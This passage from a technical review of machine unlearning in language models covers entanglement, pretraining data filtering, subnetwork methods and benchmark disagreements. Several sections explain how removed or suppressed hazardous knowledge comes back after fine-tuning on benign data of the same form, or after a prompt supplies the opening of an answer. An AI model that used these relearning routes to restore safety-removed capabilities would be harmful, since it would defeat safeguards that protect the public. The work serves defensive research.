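Entanglement is a property of a particular trained model, so a different training procedure might reduce it. People often combine the claim that knowledge is entangled with a separate claim that it is dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The second claim is about a subject such as biology or computer security, and it would hold even for a model with no entanglement.

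### When the knowledge itself is dual-use

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can't fully control what a model can do, because harmless pieces of knowledge can combine into harmful abilities. A model that has unlearned one chemical synthesis may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept, or find another route to a harmful substance. Removing the ordinary chemistry too would prevent this, but students and drug developers need it. Software security has the same problem, since writing secure code requires understanding the flaws that attackers exploit.

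Suppose a dangerous fact C follows from two harmless facts, A and B. A developer could keep the model from inferring C by removing A or B, but that is deliberate collateral forgetting. Weakening the model's ability to reason would do even more damage. The only other option is to train the model to reason normally except when A and B lead to C. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so a reworded prompt or a little fine-tuning may easily get around such a specific exception.

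The argument is much weaker for isolated facts. A model could not deduce from its other knowledge that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning for a similar reason, since it involves specific, identifiable data rather than a broad ability.

The dual-use argument is also no reason to prefer separation during pretraining, because a model that never read C can still infer it from A and B if it reasons well enough. Dual-use knowledge therefore limits every method, whereas better training might reduce entanglement.

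### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Earlier studies of entanglement varied the data or the unlearning algorithm and kept the model the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology from each.

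To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed to confine a subject to a small part of a network. In each of the model's 16 layers, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons form a biology subnetwork. The training treats each article according to its topic:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, pass through the whole network but update only the biology subnetwork.
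- For a random 10% of the other articles, the training switches the subnetwork off and updates the rest of the network, which learns to manage without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues trained the six models with SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and with ordinary training before that. SGTM normally ends by deleting the subnetwork, but they left it in place because they wanted to try standard unlearning methods on intact models.

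To check that the models differed, they averaged the final-layer activations over each test text and measured how far biology lay from other subjects. Separation increased with more SGTM on all three measures they used. Most of the increase came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall into two groups. Biology also moved away from the adjacent topics (medicine, chemistry and earth science), but only about two-thirds as far as from everything else.

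They then unlearned biology with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a form of gradient difference that gives more weight to words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) uses no biology text. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{WDR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell]-\lambda\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

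Here $n$ is the number of weights and $\theta_0$ their values before unlearning. No method trained on the adjacent topics at this stage. For every method and model, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds each. They compared the models once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4 from its starting value. The table shows how much less the loss on benign text rose in the most disentangled models than in the one trained without SGTM.

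| Method | Retain topics | Adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times less | about 4 times less |
| WDR | about 1.3 times less, with overlapping error ranges | same ordering, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 times less | no clear ordering |

The data and algorithms were the same for all six models, so the differences must come from the models. The result for WGA is the most convincing, because it also holds for adjacent topics that the unlearning procedure didn't protect. WDR may have gained little because it doesn't aim at biology.

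For RMU, a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms, because its effect on the retain loss was only about a hundredth the size of WDR's, even in the most entangled model. RMU's serious harm is to knowledge near the removed content, and there the experiment found no clear benefit from disentanglement. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences in adjacent loss may have been too small to detect.

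They acknowledge that SGTM may change other properties of a model besides entanglement. For example, it also concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of weights, which alone could make that knowledge easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level of SGTM, and the five seeds varied only the unlearning. The one exception to the trend in the RMU results was the 20% model, which did about as well as the disentangled group. Chance differences between pretraining runs could explain this, and could also have affected the other comparisons.

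The experiment supports the realistic version of the view. Entanglement, or something that changes along with it, made forgetting harder but not impossible.

### Leaving the text out of pretraining

The most direct way to separate knowledge is never to teach the model the unwanted part. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter sent the documents flagged in the final phase to a classifier, which kept almost half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

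The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biosecurity questions when they had to complete a sentence instead of choosing a letter. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

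O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent decline in ability outside biology on MMLU and three other general tests. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives better evidence about benign knowledge near the removed content. It treated medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a related harmless one, and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. It then compared the filtered model's loss on the correct answers to test questions with an unfiltered model's.

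Across four model sizes, before any unlearning, filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.24 to 1.39 and on biology questions by 0.30 to 0.49. The loss on general questions changed by between −0.10 and +0.03. The increase for biology was about a quarter to a third of the increase for medicine, so medical texts evidently teach a good deal of biology. A retrained reference would have the same gap, so a comparison with it wouldn't count the lost biology as damage, even though people who need that knowledge would still be without it.

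Filtering whole documents also discards harmless passages in the same document as unwanted ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. Neither version of their method trains the model to predict the unwanted tokens, but one leaves them in the input and the other replaces them with a placeholder. With medicine again as the target, they trained models of 521 million parameters at many filter strengths. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects.

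Glarou and Jaggi go further and suppress the subject during pretraining. Their method, DETER, filters out documents and, after every 50 ordinary steps, takes one gradient-ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. The next table gives results for their largest models, which have about one billion parameters. The first three columns show the increase in loss relative to no filtering. The last shows how many million tokens of medical text were needed to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

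| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

DETER suppressed medical knowledge almost as much as RMU did and damaged biology knowledge about half as much. Both methods used the same filter and the same amount of medical text, so the comparison favours acting during pretraining. But the advantage depends on model size. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, DETER raised the biology loss slightly more than RMU did (1.01 against 0.96). The largest model also used a gentler setting than the others, which makes the trend across sizes harder to interpret.

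The benefit of token filtering is less obvious here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Biology lost about a third as much as medicine under both kinds of filtering. But these runs don't compare the filtering methods at equal medical loss, so they don't contradict the earlier result.

It is surprising that DETER works at all, because it uses gradient ascent, which wrecked finished models. Ordinary training between the suppression steps presumably repairs much of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at 521 million parameters, suppressing from the start did less harm to biology than starting after 60% of training. Early suppression compared less well with a late start in smaller models. They suggest that a small model needs longer to develop distinct representations of medicine, and that suppressing medicine before then disrupts features it shares with other subjects.

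### Giving a subject its own weights

Filters miss some biology text, such as an article about a disease that may be labelled "medicine". SGTM partly protects against this because, once the subnetwork handles most biology, training on unlabelled biology text tends to use and update it too.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, a total of 144 million tokens, and deleted the subnetwork after training. The model then predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two numbers:

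$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

With a filter, every missed token counts in full, so leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage under SGTM fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

An experiment on Wikipedia compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. Its loss on the adjacent topics fell between theirs, so it kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter but less than the weak one. SGTM slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5% less compute would. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge, because more of the training went to other subjects.

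Shilov and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, and they measured knowledge only by the loss on text. SGTM also sets aside weights for a subject chosen in advance, which is impractical when any of a million documents might need to be removed.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, address that case. Their models, called NULLs, divide the MLP neurons in each layer into a shared backbone and a pool of "sinks". In the main experiment, the backbone had 500 neurons and the pool 8,000. Each of about six million Wikipedia articles activated the whole backbone and its own random selection of 100 sinks. The article's title determined the selection, so there was no need to store a list of each article's sinks.

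No one specifies which facts the model should store in the sinks and which in the backbone. The backbone is used in every training step, so updates from other articles keep disrupting what it has learned from any one article. An article's sinks are subject to far less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first, and training then does little to store those facts in the backbone. Facts that many articles repeat still build up in the backbone. The developer can unlearn an article without further training by no longer activating its sinks.

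Ghosal and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters on fill-in-the-blank questions. They scored each fact with the truth ratio,

$$TR=\frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{average }P(\text{plausible wrong answers})},$$

after adjusting each probability for the answer's length. Above 1, the model prefers the correct answer. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the ratio for most facts found only in that article fell to nearly zero. It hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. On average, the results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied for comparison, lowered both kinds of fact at similar rates, much as existing methods did on *DUSK*.

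The design didn't reduce benign performance. The NULL averaged 0.560 on four general tests, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size, a difference well within the error range. NULLs also worked for a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. When the books shared one set of sinks, switching off that set gave the same loss on the books as never training on them.

These are the cleanest results for adjacent knowledge among the methods here, but the method suits copyright better than biosecurity. A NULL keeps whatever several sources have in common, including hazardous knowledge that appears in many papers. To remove that knowledge, a developer would have to group all those papers as one source before training, which brings back the labelling problem.

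Permanent deletion is a further difficulty. Switching sinks off leaves the knowledge in the weights, where someone with a copy of the model could switch it on again. Ghosal and colleagues mention setting the sinks to zero as a permanent alternative, but their experiments only switch them off. Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so 80 separate deletions would erase about

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac1{80}\right)^{80}\approx 63\%$$

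of all sinks, including most of those that any other article relies on. Permanent deletion could therefore cause heavy collateral forgetting after a modest number of requests.

### What early separation costs

All these methods have to be applied during pretraining, so they can't help a developer who receives a deletion request for a finished model. Developers also have to decide what to separate before they know what people will want removed. NULLs ease this problem by making every source removable, but Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for a request that doesn't match a source defined at the start. Separation doesn't have to begin with the first training step, though. In the entanglement experiment, the model that began SGTM after 40% of its training still ended up in the disentangled group, while the models that began after 60% or 80% gained much less.

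Classifier errors can remove a lot of benign text. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% at a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A stricter standard for removal would keep more benign documents but also more hazardous ones, and Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. In their larger models, removing more text compensated for a poor classifier but worsened performance on everything else.

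Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied later in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and placed a scientific abstract containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Benign users could benefit from the same ability by pasting in ordinary virology that a filter had removed. This would work for a missing fact, but probably less well for a whole missing field.

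A developer can avoid part of the conflict by offering two models. Rathi and Radford call pretraining filtering a blunt instrument that is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge. They suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, made by training the filtered model on the removed text. SGTM produces both from one training run, because removing the subnetwork turns the full model into the public one. Offering two models is the only proposal here that deals with dual-use knowledge directly, because a vaccine researcher can keep the information that the public version lacks. Instead of solving the technical problem, the developer has to decide whom to trust with the full model.

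Of these methods, filtering is the one developers say they use. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories include basic data filtering in their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' statements and found that none gave precise details of what the filter removed, how much it removed, or how the developer checked the result. A more recent statement, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. Beam's developers say future filters will include detection tailored to individual harms.

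## Does repairing benign knowledge bring the removed content back?

Most developers can't go back to pretraining, so they have to protect or repair the benign knowledge in a finished model. Researchers disagree about whether this is safe. Some think unlearning only suppresses the removed content, so training on nearby benign data is likely to bring it back. Others think well-chosen benign data make the forgetting more precise by teaching the model the boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Ko and colleagues' one-shot repair, which revived up to 45 of 50 harmful answers, supports the first view. The SUITE experiments support the second, because retain data close to the removed content helped several methods remove more of that content while preserving more benign knowledge.

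### Suppression or deletion

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* first reported benign relearning in 2024. Researchers had sometimes tested unlearned models by fine-tuning them on data that contained the answers, so the models could have learned them again. The new experiments left the answers out. In one, the researchers used gradient ascent to remove ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small model, and chose one book by each author. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the same authors that never mentioned the chosen books. In another, Llama-2-7B had unlearned Harry Potter, and the fine-tuning text never contained the words "Hermione" or "Granger".

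The fine-tuned models produced the missing keywords in more than 70% of tests when the unlearning had been brief. Nobody can deduce an invented book title from an author's other books, so the titles must have survived in the weights. The researchers conclude that current methods suppress a model's outputs without robustly removing the knowledge.

The longer the unlearning had run, though, the more strongly the keywords were suppressed and the harder they were to bring back. But every step of gradient ascent also adds to the collateral damage.

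The conclusion is less secure for hazardous knowledge. The researchers took models that had unlearned WMDP's subjects and fine-tuned them on general text related to 15 of its questions. The text did not directly answer any test question. In one published example, GPT-4 rated the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards and 8 again after the fine-tuning. A model can sometimes reason from general biology to a specific answer, so some of this recovery could be new learning.

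### Does related text restore more?

Hu and colleagues added three grades of relearning data to BLUR. For Harry Potter trivia, the closest text is about Harry, the middle grade is about wizards and magic, and the lowest is Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. For WMDP, the middle grade is college biology. For RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, the closest text is about films and celebrities, and the middle grade is about car brands.

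The table shows how much of the original model's answers to the removed questions reappeared, measured by word overlap. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from the original on the forget set while matching it elsewhere.

| Benchmark and method | After unlearning | Closest text | Middle grade | Latin filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
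| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more relevant text tends to restore more knowledge. This holds well for Harry Potter and WMDP, but on RWKU, text about cars restored almost as much knowledge of celebrities as text about celebrities did, and slightly more after unlearning with NPO. The filler text lowered all three RWKU scores, although Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score in every case.

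Some of the gains may only reflect a return to normal English. Gradient ascent had left the WMDP model writing garbled text, and Latin filler, which can't teach biology, still raised its overlap from 0.122 to 0.155. The filler may have loosened the suppression. It may also have raised the overlap by making the output less garbled, because ordinary sentences share more words with any answer.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, also found that BLUR's models made one pass through each dataset, so the larger datasets gave them more training updates. When they repeated the comparison with the same number of updates for every dataset and recorded the best score during training, the closest text lost most of its advantage. On Harry Potter, even the filler restored about as much as the other two.

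### Sentence form against topic

Yoon and colleagues argue that similarity of sentence form matters most. To test this, they removed ten of TOFU's authors from a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all 200. The questions they tried to recover all give details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the author's full name. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two benign datasets. The first contained other questions about the removed authors, such as what genre they write in. The second contained questions asking for the full names of retained authors, in the same form as the removed questions. The second set was about twice as similar to the removed questions by edit distance (0.45 against 0.23).

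They fine-tuned a reference model in the same way, after retraining it without data on the ten authors. The next table shows the percentage of removed names that came back, counting only exact full names.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same form | Retrained reference, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
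| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The scores change in increments of ten points, which suggests the test had only about ten questions, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and also with Phi-1.5. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but all of them later returned. Models trained to refuse, with "I don't know" answers or DPO, also recovered almost completely within a few steps.

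Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the wording that the answers share. A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is", and every training example with that opening lowers the opening's probability. Each name appears in far fewer examples, so its probability falls less. To check this, Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening themselves, and the unlearned model completed it with the correct name in about 90% of cases, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on benign questions of the same form would work in a similar way, by restoring the opening so that the model can go on to produce the name.

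This is good evidence that the names were still there, but weaker evidence that syntax is the cause, because the two datasets differ in more than form. Questions about retained authors train the model to go from a birthplace and date to a name, which is what the test requires. Most questions about the removed authors go from the name to a fact. That dataset contains the missing names, but the retrained reference still couldn't produce them when given a birthplace and date. As with Chang and Lee's neighbour sets, questions of the same form also ask for the same kind of fact.

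A second experiment used Harry Potter knowledge that Llama-2-7B had acquired in pretraining. Text about Harry and his friends had little effect, although it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Trivia about other fictional worlds raised the scores substantially, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain scores above that level. This version of Llama had no chat training, so the trivia probably also taught it to answer questions neatly, which would raise its scores from the GPT-4o judge.

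An experiment with a biochemistry article shows that learning how to answer doesn't fully explain the recovery. After removing the article, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the model either on sentences copied from it with the key terms replaced by nonsense, or on nonsense questions in the same form as the test questions. The altered sentences restored the answers almost completely after about 24 steps, while the nonsense questions restored much less. But the altered sentences kept some of the article's vocabulary, including the name of the enzyme it discusses, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sentences' form from that of their topic.

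Edit distance also doesn't explain BLUR's results, although Yoon and colleagues suggest it largely does. All of BLUR's relearning texts score between 0.18 and 0.23 for similarity to the removed content. Latin filler scores 0.18, so scores this low probably reflect little more than chance overlap between letters.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning fails because the forget questions all look alike, varying them should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in a different style while keeping the answer the same. One rewrite begins with a writer's birth date and ends by asking whether the reader knows who the writer was. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other.

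When gradient ascent used the rewritten questions, no names came back after 50 or more unlearning steps, however long the later fine-tuning lasted. Supplying the opening of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after more steps. Paraphrases from the smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

Paraphrasing also protected benign knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Average utility rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on questions about retained authors and from 0.40 to 0.49 on real authors, but hardly changed on general facts (0.606 against 0.610). The model was still badly damaged, since the probability of the correct answer about retained authors was only 0.06.

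The later fine-tuning used questions in their original form, which the rewritten forget set no longer resembled. A stricter test would fine-tune the model on benign questions written in the new styles. Without that test, it's unclear whether paraphrasing removed the names or only kept this particular fine-tuning from restoring them.

### The same data can protect or restore

Chang and Lee found that retain data of the same form as the forget data generally gave benign questions of that form the best protection during unlearning. Yoon and colleagues found that training on such data after unlearning restored the removed content most readily. Both findings can be true because the later training lacks the forget term used during unlearning.

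By the earlier gradient estimate, a joint step on a forget example $f$ and a retain example $r$ changes the loss on $f$ by about $\eta(\|\nabla\ell_f\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla\ell_f\cdot\nabla\ell_r)$. A later repair step on $r$ alone lacks the first term, so it changes the loss on $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_f\cdot\nabla\ell_r$. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their dot product is 0.6 and $\lambda=1$, the joint step raises the loss on $f$ by $0.4\eta$ and lowers the loss on $r$ by the same amount. The repair step lowers the loss on $r$ by $\eta$ and the loss on $f$ by $0.6\eta$. Yoon and colleagues measured these overlaps in unlearned models and found that the gradient from the removed questions was much closer to the gradient from same-form data than to the gradient from other facts about the same authors.

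A developer can keep the forget term in place during every repair, but that doesn't help once other people fine-tune the model. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company offering fine-tuning could reject data about a removed topic, but would have little reason to reject harmless questions with the same sentence form. Customers often fine-tune only a small set of added weights to save memory, and in these experiments that restored the names faster than training the whole model.

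Same-form retain data might also make forgetting more durable. If retain data preserve the general form of an answer, as Zhang and colleagues guessed, a later repair would have no suppressed wording to restore. The evidence is mixed. SCRUB normally trains on retain data too, and it was the most vulnerable of the three methods. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, leaving the same-form questions out of SUITE's retain set lowered JensUn++'s benign average from 50.5 to 48.5, a larger drop than leaving out any other group caused. Forgetting was complete with or without them, but the comparison doesn't include a relearning test.

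### Two tests of JensUn++

SUITE tests whether removed facts return when a developer repairs a model with its own retain data. JensUn++ had removed all 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B. Ten more passes through the retain set, with no forget term, brought back four of them (16%). The test is demanding in that the retain set includes questions of the same form as the removed ones. But the model had already practised the retain questions during unlearning, and unfamiliar benign data might disturb it more.

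Small changes to JensUn++ had a large effect on how much the repair brought back. The method puts "Unfortunately" before its refusal. Without this word, 8% of the facts remained before the repair and 48% after it. Without balancing the forget and retain gradients, the method needed a much higher learning rate to forget everything, and the repair then brought back 44%. Testing only before the repair would have shown little difference between these versions.

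JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse after it has begun the old answer, which is the situation Yoon and colleagues created by supplying an opening. Without this part of the training, 48% of the facts remained even before any repair. This training may explain why JensUn++ held up better than the refusal methods Yoon and colleagues tested.

Removing several topics in sequence also tests whether removed content comes back, because each new round of training could revive the earlier topics. After JensUn++ had removed all four SUITE topics from Llama, none of the facts from the first three could be elicited, while 12% remained for the last, Britney Spears's conservatorship. But every later round also trained the model to refuse with the same sentence, which probably reinforced the earlier refusals. Sequential unlearning is therefore a weaker test of reactivation than training on benign data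 alone.

### A theory of why related data reach the removed content

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study how later fine-tuning undoes safety training. They didn't study unlearning, but their equations allow any definition of an acceptable answer, including one that reveals no removed content. Let $S$ be the probability of such an answer. For an answer of one token, a training step on another prompt changes it by about

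$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\,(\pi^{+}-\pi^{-})^{\top}K\,(p-\pi).$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the model's token probabilities on the tested prompt, given that the answer is acceptable or unacceptable, respectively. On the training prompt, $p$ is the target distribution and $\pi$ is the model's current one. The kernel matrix $K$, computed from products of the two prompts' gradients, measures how strongly a change in the model's scores on the training prompt carries over to the tested prompt. If $K$ is zero, the training can't affect the removed content. $K$ tends to be larger when the two prompts have more in common inside the model.

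The factor $S(1-S)$ fits the finding that longer unlearning is harder to reverse. It is 0.09 for a model that reveals the content 10% of the time and about 0.01 for one that reveals it 1% of the time. All else equal, the second model therefore starts to change about nine times more slowly.

Huang and colleagues split the last bracket into a driving force from the new data, $p$, and a rebound force from the model's own output, $-\pi$. In the simplest case, where $K$ is the identity matrix, the rebound force is

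$$-S\sum_i(\pi_i^{+})^2+(1-S)\sum_i(\pi_i^{-})^2 .$$

After successful unlearning, $S$ is close to 1 and the first sum dominates. That sum is 1 if the model always avoids the content with the same token and 0.1 if it spreads its answers evenly over ten tokens. Training data with less varied answers should therefore produce a stronger rebound, and the safety experiments were consistent with this.

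Yoon and colleagues' paraphrasing fits the idea only loosely, since they varied the questions but not the answers. JensUn++ fits it badly, because it trains a single refusal sentence yet had the lowest share of facts remaining after relearning of the methods compared. The theory also assumes that the pattern of coupling in $K$ stays fairly stable during training. Earlier work supports this assumption for ordinary fine-tuning over a limited number of steps, but gradient ascent may change a model too much for the assumption to hold.

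The theory also makes a more directly relevant prediction, that models regain a lost trained behaviour faster than they first acquired it. This held both in safety training and in a task about positive or negative sentiment. By the same logic, an unlearned model should regain removed knowledge faster than a model that never had it could learn it.

### Excess reactivation

This difference in speed suggests a way to separate reactivation from new learning. A developer can give the same repair to the unlearned model and to a retrained reference, then compare how far their scores on the removed content rise. The excess reactivation is

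$$E=(F_u'-F_u)-(F_r'-F_r),$$

where $F$ is the score on removed content, $u$ stands for the unlearned model, $r$ for the reference, and the prime marks scores after the repair. The second bracket is what the repair data can teach a model that never had the knowledge.

The following numbers are invented. They show accuracy in percent on a four-option test after two different repairs.

| Repair data | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Raw rise | Excess reactivation |
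|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology textbook | 26 → 41 | 25 → 34 | 15 | 6 |
| Short benign questions | 26 → 33 | 25 → 26 | 7 | 6 |

Both repairs brought back the same amount of removed knowledge. The textbook raised the test score twice as much as the other repair, but most of its effect came from ordinary biology that would help any model answer the test.

Excess reactivation can mislead if unlearning pushed a model's score below that of the retrained reference. AGT-AO scored 0 on the removed Harry Potter books, while the reference scored 21. If a repair raised AGT-AO to 21 and left the reference unchanged, the excess would be 21 points even though the two models would then score the same. Evaluations should therefore also report the final gap between the models, $F_u'-F_r'$.

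Excess reactivation can be calculated from Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment. The reference stayed at zero throughout, so every name that returned counts as excess. Paraphrasing the forget set is therefore the only defence described so far with a measured excess reactivation, which was zero for gradient ascent with enough unlearning steps. Yoon and colleagues focused on recovering the names and didn't report how much benign knowledge the same fine-tuning repaired.

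The relearning tests of RMU-LAT, MUDMAN, random noise augmentation and JensUn++ all concern knowledge from pretraining, as does Ko and colleagues' repair, and retraining a reference model without that knowledge would cost far too much. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are a partial substitute, because they were trained without most of the hazardous text. They resisted the Wikipedia fine-tuning that undid circuit breaking, which implies a large excess for circuit breaking. For the other defences, TOFU and *DUSK* already supply a retrained reference, so testing each repair would need only one extra fine-tuning run.

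## Why published results disagree

The same method can appear to preserve benign knowledge in one paper and badly damage it in another. For example, *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that JensUn, the refusal method that preceded JensUn++, removes all the targeted knowledge and lowers MMLU accuracy by about two points. When Ling and colleagues applied JensUn to WMDP, MMLU accuracy fell to chance level.

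### JensUn in the hands of two groups

Like its successor, JensUn trains the model to refuse, in this case with "No idea", and bases both of its losses on the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The argument for this choice is that it brings the forget gradient much closer in size to the retain gradient in the first training steps, since the retain gradient starts at zero. If the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability $q$, the forget gradient with respect to the raw output scores has total size $2(1-q)$ under the KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ under JensUn's. For $q=0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. The forget and retain gradients are still not fully balanced, so JensUn++ also rescales the forget gradient.

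In its 2025 conference abstract, *Unlearning That Lasts* claimed a better balance of forgetting and utility. The figures below come from a 2026 revision. Its main test, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 forget questions about five historical topics and 500 retain questions about related events, such as the Apollo 11 mission. For LPF, "removed knowledge" is the percentage of forget questions that the model answers correctly for at least one wording of the question. For WMDP, "removed knowledge" is the average accuracy in biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%.

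| Test and model | Method | Removed knowledge, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, Llama-3.2-3B | JensUn | 76.0 → 0.0 | 59.6 → 57.7 |
| LPF, Llama-3.2-3B | RMU | 76.0 → 12.0 | 59.6 → 49.6 |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B | JensUn | 53.9 → 26.1 | 58.1 → 24.0 |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 53.9 → 27.6 | 58.1 → 56.5 |
| WMDP, Qwen3-8B | JensUn | 63.5 → 27.6 | 72.9 → 26.1 |
| WMDP, Qwen3-8B | RMU | 63.5 → 30.8 | 72.9 → 57.3 |

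The two papers rank JensUn and RMU in opposite order on MMLU. An unlucky run can't explain the WMDP result, because 24.0% is an average over ten runs. Model size can't explain it either, since Singh and colleagues report that their findings also hold on Llama-3.1-8B.

The form of the forget data is a more likely cause. LPF consists of short questions with answers of a few words, whereas the WMDP forget sets contain long documents. JensUn repeats "No idea" until the refusal is as long as the text it replaces. A document also doesn't come with a question to refuse, so anyone who applies JensUn to WMDP has to choose the text that precedes the refusal. A poor choice could teach the model to write "No idea" after almost any text.

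Unlearning long text doesn't necessarily damage benign knowledge. Singh and colleagues also used JensUn on RWKU, where the forget set consists of paragraphs about famous people, and MMLU fell from 63.4% to 63.2%. But they chose a learning rate of $8\times10^{-7}$ there, less than a twelfth of the $10^{-5}$ they chose for LPF. The model differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text length, but it does show how much a good learning rate can vary between benchmarks.

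Ling and colleagues' results on MUSE also point to tuning. On the Harry Potter books, their JensUn model could still reproduce most of the text it was meant to forget, scoring 80.7, compared with 99.8 before unlearning. Its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell only from 66.9 to 61.3. On the news articles, it forgot none of the knowledge it was meant to forget. So the same group found JensUn too weak on MUSE and far too strong on the other benchmark, as one would expect if its settings suited neither.

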